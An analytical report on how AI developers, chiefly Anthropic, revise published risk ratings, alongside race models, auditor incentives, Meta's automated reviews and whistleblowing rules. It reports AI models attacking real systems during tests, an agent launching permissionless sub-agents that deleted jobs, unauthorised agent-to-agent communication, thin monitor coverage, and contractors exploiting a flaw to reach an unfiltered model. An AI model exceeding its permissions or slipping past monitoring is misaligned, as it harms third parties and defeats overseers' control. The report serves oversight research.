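A developer that finds a mistake in the assessment record of a model already in use can correct the text, change the risk rating or restrict the model. Correcting the text takes little effort, but a worse rating may oblige the company to add safeguards, and restricting the model may drive customers away. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is the best-documented case of a developer revising a published rating.

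### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that read conversations and block any that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where hired contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

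The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never received the conversations that the classifiers would have caught. If the flag had switched off only the blocking, the growing number of logged warnings might have alerted someone much sooner.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor. It added in a footnote that such a person could probably have got a job with one of them before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer (someone paid to try to make a model misbehave).

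When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it appeared to have met the conditions its assessment called for, but tens of thousands of contractors did not get the filtered model that customers received. This gap changes how Anthropic's earlier releases should be classified.

### What the search of old transcripts could find

Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message people sent through the platforms during those eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

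| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a few conversations covered knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

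The search was weakest on red-teaming. Anthropic notes in a footnote that a malicious person could gain access through a red-teaming job, where their requests would look much like everyone else's. Yet staff read only 30 of these 378 transcripts. Even if all 30 were harmless, more than 30 of the 378 could still have been harmful, at 95% confidence. Reading the rest would have added little to the time the search took, although a reader may struggle to tell a real attacker from a colleague paid to imitate one.

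The shortness of the conversations is also only partly reassuring, because one person could have held many of them. Anthropic itself argues elsewhere in the report for keeping customer data for 30 days because someone developing a weapon may spread the work over many requests that each look harmless. A search that flags individual transcripts could easily miss such a person. The search also depends on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous content, and reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would have given an idea of how much the model missed.

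The search makes widespread misuse unlikely, but it cannot rule out misuse by one careful person. Anthropic seems to accept that there may be other gaps, since it wrote that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological filters, while Anthropic was limiting that model to selected partners. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but this access had been possible for several weeks.

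### Which February rating Anthropic revised

Accounts of the re-rating differ. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now considers the risk its models posed in February to have been "low", after originally publishing "very low". Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* says the rating changed from "very low" to "low but not negligible" for chemical and biological weapons in general. Ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic retroactively changed the rating for known weapons, while the rating for novel weapons stayed at "low", with substantial uncertainty.

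These accounts are most consistent if Anthropic revised only its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. That rating is also more likely to have started at "very low", because Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons below the risk from novel ones when it assessed Mythos Preview in April. The accounts still differ on whether the new rating includes the words "but not negligible".

The February rating was wrong because the assessors overlooked one way people could access the models. Anthropic wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". As a result, the record described safeguards that did not apply to a large group of users, though the capability tests may have been accurate and the company's decisions may have followed from the record.

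The rating stood for nearly six months, from 24 February to 14 August. The gap closed in April, so Anthropic probably knew of it for about four months before publishing the new rating. It kept to its schedule of one Risk Report every three to six months, but it could have told readers in April, with a short dated note, that the February rating was in doubt.

Anthropic is not known to have withdrawn any model in response to the correction. This seems reasonable, because the problem was in how contractors accessed the models, and turning on the filters would fix it. Anthropic says it disclosed the gap partly so that other developers would check their own systems for the same problem. The Next Web found that no competitor had published anything comparable.

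### The separate rise in the misalignment rating

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. The new rating applied to the current models, and Anthropic did not say the February rating had been wrong. It wrote that its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but that it chose the higher one because it had become less certain.

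Ai.rud.is attributes the rise mainly to tests of Claude Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had switched off the usual safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. The institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on its own initiative. The tests took place between 25 and 28 July, after the report's cut-off date of 15 July, and Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts. Anthropic deserves some credit for counting these tests, since it could have left them for the next report.

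thezvi agrees with the new rating but has less faith in the arguments behind it. One of them, in his summary, is that a model planning serious harm would have to reason about it at length and would therefore get caught at least once. He replies that Anthropic had failed to notice its models' unintended internet access until it looked back through old tests. His objection is strong, because the argument depends on monitoring that works on the day it is needed.

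According to ai.rud.is, the incidents behind the higher rating happened in a part of Anthropic's internal traffic where its main monitor checked only 0.2% of the activity. If each step had an independent 0.2% chance of being checked, a run of 100 steps would have had about an 18% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), and the monitor would still have had to detect the problem. Anthropic monitors some other traffic much more closely, including 25% of the important actions taken by common coding agents.

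#### A review by one of the models under review

Before publication, Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 whether the misalignment section misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. The model had access to internal Slack channels, confidential documents and the company's code, and it finished its review in 24 minutes. The review was favourable overall, and the model found no claim that it thought the authors knew to be false.

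Anthropic published the review, including three criticisms:

- One passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed for a collection of alignment research.
- Anthropic had completely redacted one of the period's most informative incidents, when it could have published a summary without the sensitive details.
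- The section did not give the real source of the higher rating, which the review traced to other developers' systems more than to Anthropic's own.

The failed data filter matters because a model trained on research about deceptive AI, or on the tests themselves, may learn what its testers are looking for. That would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair overall but found the third somewhat excessive, since part of its uncertainty came from incidents with its own models. Clubic reports that Anthropic added some caveats in response. Anthropic also said that the first two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time.

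A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Claude models, as the review acknowledged, and a misaligned one could have a motive to reassure. The review's criticisms are more useful than its praise because staff or an outside reviewer can check them against the documents. The review also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had argued on both sides of the decision to raise the rating, a detail that companies rarely publish.

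#### Outside reviews in the autumn

The Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request an external review of the August report, but METR reviewed two sections. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had the internal version of the report but no other evidence, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions.

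METR had much better access for its assessment of automated research, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had judged in August that they had not crossed it.

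Five days after METR published this, Anthropic declared the threshold met, but it did not say that the August assessment had been wrong. It changed the rating without issuing a correction, and did not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold in July.

Neither review covered chemical and biological weapons, so METR did not check the one February rating that Anthropic admits was wrong.

### Tests that reached real systems

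On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The model's instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anyone who judges a model by such a test assumes that the environment is sealed.

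Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a fourth incident to the July disclosure. To disclose quickly, the company had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, including one that contained the fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR.

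Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all the known cases again is reassuring, but four cases are too few to estimate how many others the search might have missed.

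The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened before Anthropic published that model's system card, its sabotage report and the first Risk Report, but nobody noticed it for about seven months. In March, METR was somewhat reassured by several weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. That observation was accurate, but METR could not have known about the January incident, which happened in testing.

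It is debatable how much this should change the assessment of Opus 4.6. A model that has been told it is in a simulation may attack a real system without any hidden goal, so the incident is weak evidence of sabotage. It is stronger evidence about oversight, because Anthropic's confidence depended partly on being able to notice when its models misbehaved. Published accounts of the August report do not mention any change to the February sabotage rating.

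#### Questions from Congress

In a letter of 10 August from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of the US Congress asked Anthropic about the three incidents then known and complained that it had not released the relevant logs. A follow-up letter from the same office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which period and models the 141,006 reviewed test runs covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and whether it could now confirm that there had been only three incidents (there had been four).

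According to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, Anthropic also walked back its claim, made in a letter to Congress, that the incidents were best understood as the result of the configuration error and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin's statement is part of a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei replied that the company could have handled the letter better. Anthropic had claimed more than it knew, because the error explains how the models reached the internet but not why they carried on as they did once there.

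The follow-up letter also describes a missed warning at OpenAI. One of its teams saw unauthorised communication between AI agents in late May, but nobody reported its significance further up the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Because the team had already seen part of the problem, a clear duty to report it would have helped more than a better search of old transcripts.

### A rating that OpenAI reportedly lowered

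The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's biological risk rating in autumn 2025 while its staff kept finding harmful answers. If the report is correct, OpenAI revised its record in the opposite direction from Anthropic.

A lower rating could have been an honest correction, because GPT-5's public system card presents the original High rating as a precaution. Better tests might later have shown that the model gave novices little help. The harmful answers would not disprove this, because answers can violate a model's rules about dangerous topics without making a weapon easier to build.

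OpenAI's framework requires safeguards because of the High rating, so lowering the rating could allow the company to relax them. Staff who are still finding harmful answers have good reason to object. A company also gains more from lowering a rating than from raising one, so it should publish the new test results with the new rating. The newspaper's account raises a serious question about OpenAI's record, but without those results it does not show that the original rating was right.

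### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its first safety policy. Two were the late evaluations and the missing safety margin. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous rule could be read as requiring an update. Finally, it had left basic techniques out of some evaluations, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

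The missing techniques were the most important of these lapses for the assessment record, because testers who do not draw out a model's full ability may rate it as safer than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, and it did not change any ratings because of the lapse. It had noted the limitation in an internal Capability Report, so the people deciding on releases could have known about it long before the public did.

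Anthropic concluded from the exercise that its policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track compliance better. The first lesson is a convenient one for a company that has just missed its own requirements. The second led to a more useful change. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated procedure for reporting breaches of the policy, which gives employees more channels and lets them ask informally whether something might be a violation.

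Anthropic's log of policy updates contains no later list of this kind up to 26 May 2026. The August Risk Report partly fills the gap by describing specific incidents. In one, an employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of these deleted many jobs. Ai.rud.is points out that staff learned of the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

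### Change logs and silent edits

A developer can correct a safety document openly, as Anthropic did with its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The document appeared on 7 April. Three days later, Anthropic added a dated changelog at the front, listing the sections it had edited and why.

Most of the edits narrowed or clarified a statement, and one added page numbers. In one edit, the company clarified that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the monitoring. The changelog lists this as a clarification, so readers have to work out for themselves that the earlier text could have given too favourable an impression. The cover still shows only the original date.

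Other corrections are harder to trace. METR expected Anthropic to update its public sabotage report on Opus 4.6 to match a later draft. METR (2026) also expected a correction of the miscounted survey answer in the February Risk Report, but that correction may never have appeared.

OpenAI gave a date and a reason when it revised Astra's HealthBench scores. Google lists the date on which it updated the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, but readers cannot tell from a date alone what changed. These examples are too few to show how often developers edit system cards silently. Detecting a silent edit requires comparing the current file with a saved copy of the earlier one. *Silent Revision* did this for safety frameworks, and researchers could do the same for system cards if they archived each version on the day it appeared.

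There is no public evidence that any of the corrections below led a developer to withdraw or restrict a model. OpenAI did withdraw a GPT-4o update, but it did so because the model was sycophantic with users, not because someone had found an error in the update's assessment record.

| Case | Who found the error | How long it stood | Change to the text | Change to the rating | Change to the release |
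|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing biological filters | Anthropic | Gap: 11 months; February rating: nearly 6 months | Disclosed in the next Risk Report | Known weapons, most likely: "very low" to "low" | None known |
| Fourth test incident | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | Incident: about 7 months; incomplete disclosure: 41 days | New public assessment | None known | None known |
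| Mythos Preview risk update | Not stated | 3 days | Edited, with a changelog | None listed | None known |
| Miscounted survey answer | METR | Unclear whether Anthropic corrected it | Update expected | None known | None known |
| Lapses under Anthropic's first policy | Anthropic | Up to 13 months | Disclosed with the new policy | None | None known |
| Astra's HealthBench scores | OpenAI | 19 days | Scores revised, with a date and reason | None known | None known |
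| GPT-5's biological risk rating | Unclear whether there was an error | Not known | Not known | Reportedly lowered | Not known |

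## Incentives that pull decisions away from assessments

A developer loses money when it delays a release, but other people would bear most of the harm if its model caused a disaster. An executive who considers only the company's finances may therefore release a model that everyone else would want held back, even if the executive fully accepts the recorded assessment.

### When an early release pays

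As an example with invented numbers, suppose assessors estimate a 1% chance that a model will cause $10 billion of harm, and a delay would remove that risk. The delay would cost the developer $50 million in lost sales. If the harm occurred, the developer would bear 10% of it through damages and lost business.

The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, and the developer's share of that is $10 million. Since $10 million is less than $50 million, the developer releases now. Society as a whole would prefer the delay, which avoids $100 million of expected harm for $50 million. In general, the developer releases when

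share × probability × harm < cost of delay

Society would want a delay at any probability above 0.5%, because 0.5% of $10 billion is $50 million, but the developer would want one only above 5%. Between those two figures, an honest assessment doesn't stop the release. Raising the estimate from 1% to 4% would quadruple the expected harm without changing the developer's decision.

Real delays rarely remove the whole risk. If this delay only halved it, society would gain $50 million and lose $50 million, making the two options about equally good. The delay may also cost society a different amount than it costs the developer. Customers who buy from a competitor lose much less than the developer does, while patients waiting for a useful medical tool could lose more. So an override isn't always bad for the public, but the developer has no financial reason to check whether it is.

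### Adding competitors

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

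A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it ε × s × e/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

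s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%.

The formulas for all three information cases give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that the range of skill is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution:

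| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always increases risk, and adding teams usually does too. More teams don't add risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

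In the model, knowing competitors' skill makes the race more dangerous. A leader who can see a competitor close behind has a reason to cut precautions, while one who knows nothing may as well be careful. AI developers publish test scores at almost every launch, so their situation is closer to the one in which teams know each other's skill. This result does not justify keeping safety assessments secret, because the dangerous knowledge in the model is about skill, and the teams never see each other's precautions or respond to them.

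A disaster harms every team in the race, whereas the developer in the first example escapes 90% of the loss. The teams still cut precautions because they also lose when a competitor succeeds. Making disasters worse for the winner would help, because a competitor's success would then look better by comparison, which has the same effect as lowering e.

The model leaves out too much for its percentages to be forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that enmity may differ between teams and that teams may have only a vague idea of each other's skill. The model also has just one race with one winner, whereas AI developers release repeatedly and can fall behind and catch up. Nobody in the model can sue, regulate or boycott a team. But it shows why a team that would prefer a careful industry may still refuse to be the only careful team. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its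 pledge to pause.

### Assessors who depend on the people they assess

The assessors at an AI company work for the executives who want to launch, so their risk estimates may not be as honest as assumed so far. The best evidence on how much it matters who pays an assessor comes from a randomised experiment with factories in India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

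Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably never took all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things over two years:

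- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

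Under the new terms, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new terms. This suggests that their honesty depended a good deal on who had hired them and who might check their work.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall was at the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in their waste water. The fall is about half as large if a few extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

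Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants improved most because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator had used those penalties in the year before the experiment, when it cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants. Better reports might have achieved little if nobody had been likely to act on them.

#### What would carry over to AI

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that step separately.

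| In Gujarat | Possible equivalent for AI | How well it would transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Someone other than the developer chooses the reviewer | Possible, though few reviewers have the skills |
| Flat fee from a central fund | An industry or public fund pays for reviews | Easily for money, less so for access to models |
| Repeat readings at random | A second team reruns a sample of tests on the same version of the model | Well for test scores, poorly for overall judgements of risk |
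| Bonus for accuracy | Pay linked to how well the original scores hold up | Only where a second test can settle the answer |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports resembles the first row. But even an unpaid reviewer such as METR needs access, which a developer could withhold if the reviewer were harsh. Similarly, a plant in Gujarat could once look for a more lenient auditor.

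In-house assessors are even more dependent than those auditors were, since one employer controls their pay, promotion and access to evidence, and they may also own shares in the company. But many took the job because they worry about dangerous AI, and nothing public suggests that they invent scores, as some of the auditors apparently did. A more realistic worry is that findings are shaded, either because an assessor picks the gentler of two defensible phrases or because a manager edits the reviewers' conclusion, as reportedly happened with Bard.

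The Gujarat figures also suggest a test that outsiders could run. If developers published enough scores alongside their limits, an unusually large number of scores just on the safe side would be suspicious. Developers have published too few so far. One of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on AI research tasks was just on the unsafe side, and Anthropic still published it.

### Procedures kept for appearance

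An honest assessment can also go unused. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, while the daily work follows other rules. They called this decoupling. At an AI company, it would mean that assessors write careful reports that reassure customers and governments, while the launch team sets its dates without waiting for the reports. OpenAI chose a launch date for GPT-4o before the tests had begun, which looks a little like decoupling.

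For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and their work was hard to express in the metrics those companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they relied on, and raising a problem put their careers at risk.

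That study is good evidence that decoupling happened in technology companies, but weak evidence of how common it is at AI developers today. It came out a few months before Anthropic's first safety policy, and its subjects worked on product ethics, where no committee formally voted on catastrophic risk. People who feel ignored may also be more eager to talk to researchers.

Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks" (Allyn and Bond, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, 2025). He was responding to Meta's plan to automate most of its risk reviews.

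### Meta's automated risk reviews

Before 2025, human risk assessors had to approve a new feature on Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook before it could go out to billions of users. Internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained describe a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but it is still available for new kinds of risk or when a team asks for it.

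Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. The documents also show that Meta was considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Krieger pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that their employer doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Allyn and Bond report that Meta evaluates its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. The new process relies on those teams to describe their own product. This brings back part of the problem in Gujarat, because the party that wants a favourable result supplies the facts. An engineer may be able to get an easy decision without lying, by answering an ambiguous question in the more convenient way.

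Meta's audits could work like the engineers' repeat readings if the company chose cases at random and mistakes had consequences for the team. The company hasn't said how many decisions it audits or how often the auditors disagree.

In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 people who worked on risk, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). The company's privacy chief told employees that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", so "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did", as quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Human reviewers would still handle high-risk or novel products.

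By March 2026, Meta had made AI the core of its risk review programme, which handles tens of thousands of reviews a year. Protti (2026) explains in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI usually does a first pass, which experts check for accuracy. He wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Software can scan a proposal while engineers are still writing the code, which is an advantage over a human reviewer who sees it shortly before launch. But Protti's claim of better outcomes is hard to assess because he gives no error rates for the old process or the new one.

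Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, think the approach can't work. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025), they argue that an AI reviewer trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve similar products, including harmful ones. This is a serious risk if Meta trains its system that way, but Meta hasn't said that it does. Their broader claim, that AI can't identify new risks because it only repeats patterns, is too sweeping, since a system that checks proposals against written rules could well be stricter than the reviewers it replaced.

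Meta has published figures for a different automated system, which reviews changes to its code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that AI tools had greatly increased the amount of code while the share of changes that received a timely review fell. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them into use. When Meta relaxed the limit on acceptable risk from the 25th to the 50th percentile of its risk scores, the approval rate rose to about 60%.

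Changes that went through this system caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Much of that gap would exist even if the review caught nothing, because the system is designed for low-risk changes. People also tend to notice a faulty line of code sooner than a feature that slowly harms teenagers. Still, Nagappan reports the number of reviews, the change of limit and the incidents that followed, and outsiders would need the same information about the product reviews.

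Automation would also inflate any measure of agreement between reviews and releases. If a form generates the requirements and the product team certifies that it has met them, the recorded assessment and the release decision will almost always match.

Meta isn't entirely free to reshape the process. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that Meta has had to conduct privacy reviews since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Decisions about products and data in the European Union stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, so the change may affect European users less.

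### What pushes the other way

In the invented example, the developer would wait if liability made it bear more than half of the harm instead of a tenth. This is difficult to arrange for very large disasters because nobody can collect more than a company owns. If a company with $1 billion in assets caused $10 billion of harm, other people would bear at least 90% of it, however strict the law was.

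Reputation could matter more. The developer's expected loss from releasing is $10 million, which is $40 million less than the cost of waiting. A 1% chance of losing a further $4 billion in company value would make the two equal, and $4 billion is a small fraction of what the largest developers are worth. But reputation only discourages release if the public would learn of the harm and connect it to the model, so it is a better safeguard against a spectacular accident than against many small injuries that nobody traces back.

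One former Meta employee told Allyn and Bond that faster reviews seemed "almost self-defeating", because every launch attracts scrutiny that "regularly finds issues the company should have taken more seriously". If so, repeated embarrassment had not been enough to make Meta slow its reviews.

Customer demand can push release decisions toward safety assessments or away from them. A bank may refuse to buy a model that leaks data, but the users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update before its launch seemed to like it. Customers are also unlikely to penalize a developer for a small chance of catastrophe, because they have little way of noticing it.

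Companies also have to keep their staff, and skilled researchers can easily find other work, so the threat of resignations may have prevented some bad decisions that outsiders never heard about. An actual resignation is a less reliable check. It brings publicity, but it also removes someone who was willing to object, so the company's next assessment may contain fewer objections.

#### Reporting a breach without leaving

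Employees who see their company break its own rules need a way to report it without losing their jobs. Anthropic's *RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy*, published in December 2025, sets out such a procedure for suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for better protection of AI insiders, explains how the procedure works.

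Anthropic's employees and board members can report concerns anonymously through an outside company's software, and the policy seems to cover research partners and outside evaluators too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic treats raising such a concern internally as legally protected from retaliation, though AIWI was still trying to establish the legal basis for this. The company also promised to check compliance with the policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews.

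This is one of three channels that Anthropic describes on its voluntary commitments page. The others are an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

The Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide on releases, so a complaint about a release will often concern the officer's own decision and should go to the president. That is better than having the officer judge his own decision, but the president is also a company executive. Letting complaints go to the board or the Trust would be more independent.

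The policy also covers only breaches. An employee can report a team for skipping a required review, but may have nothing to report if they think the chief executive made a terrible decision by the correct procedure, because Anthropic's rules give him and the officer the right to make it. Channels of this kind are much better suited to catching a bypass of the procedure than an override made within it.

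Employees may not dare to use them. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, showing that in 2021, 75% of insiders whose cases succeeded had first reported the problem inside their company. In 95% of the retaliation cases that the agency documented, the victim had done the same. Most people report internally first, and an employer can hardly punish people for going to the regulator if it doesn't know they did, so the second figure does not mean that 95% of internal reports lead to retaliation. But it does mean that a promise of protection needs supporting evidence.

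Useful evidence would include the number of reports, how many people chose to stay anonymous and how many later suffered for reporting. Anthropic has informally shared some data on the use of its reporting system with METR. AIWI says Anthropic would be the first AI company to publish such data regularly. When Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI was the only other major developer of the six to have done so, and it had acted after the scandals of 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. Their employees may have good channels for reporting, but outsiders couldn't check. Any legal protection is also easier to rely on when the company's own rules are public.

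### Telling the explanations apart

The release-cost model can explain any decision after the event. If a company releases, the delay must have cost too much, and if it waits, its share of the harm must have been large enough. Testing the model requires estimating the costs beforehand, or comparing many cases to see whether companies heed warnings more often when doing so costs less. Anthropic's rejection of an early Claude Opus 4 snapshot cost little, and OpenAI's delay of Astra was short, so both fit the model. Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview off general sale cost it more, but a defender of the model could argue that the publicity made up for it, and nobody outside the company has the figures to settle the matter.

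The race model predicts that developers will cut precautions when competitors are close, a claim that could more easily be proved wrong. Clauses about competitors in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies show that both companies at least sometimes reason this way. Anthropic's six-week delay in developing new models counts against the simplest version of the prediction, unless the company expected others to slow down as well. A proper test would compare how long developers spend on safety testing before launches with and without a competing release in the same few weeks.

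Of these incentives, assessors' dependence on the party they assess has by far the best evidence, because researchers in Gujarat changed the terms on which auditors worked and the same audit firms then reported differently. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI assessments. METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest, and they were sometimes less reassuring than the company's own reports. Bias could explain the difference, but so could honest disagreement between the two groups of experts.

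Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with different safeguards, so in at least one case decisions were not completely decoupled from assessments. The milder claim, that companies follow their procedures when it suits them, is probably true of most organisations, but it fits every release described so far and so can't help predict the next one.

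## Laws that require developers to follow and correct their assessments

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has stricter rules on correcting an assessment. None of the three state laws forbids a chief executive from overruling the company's safety reviewers. An override complies with the framework if the framework gives the chief executive the final say, as OpenAI's does.

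### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

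The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and security. Another is how the developer reviews its assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must therefore describe how its assessments inform these decisions, but it can choose how much weight to give them.

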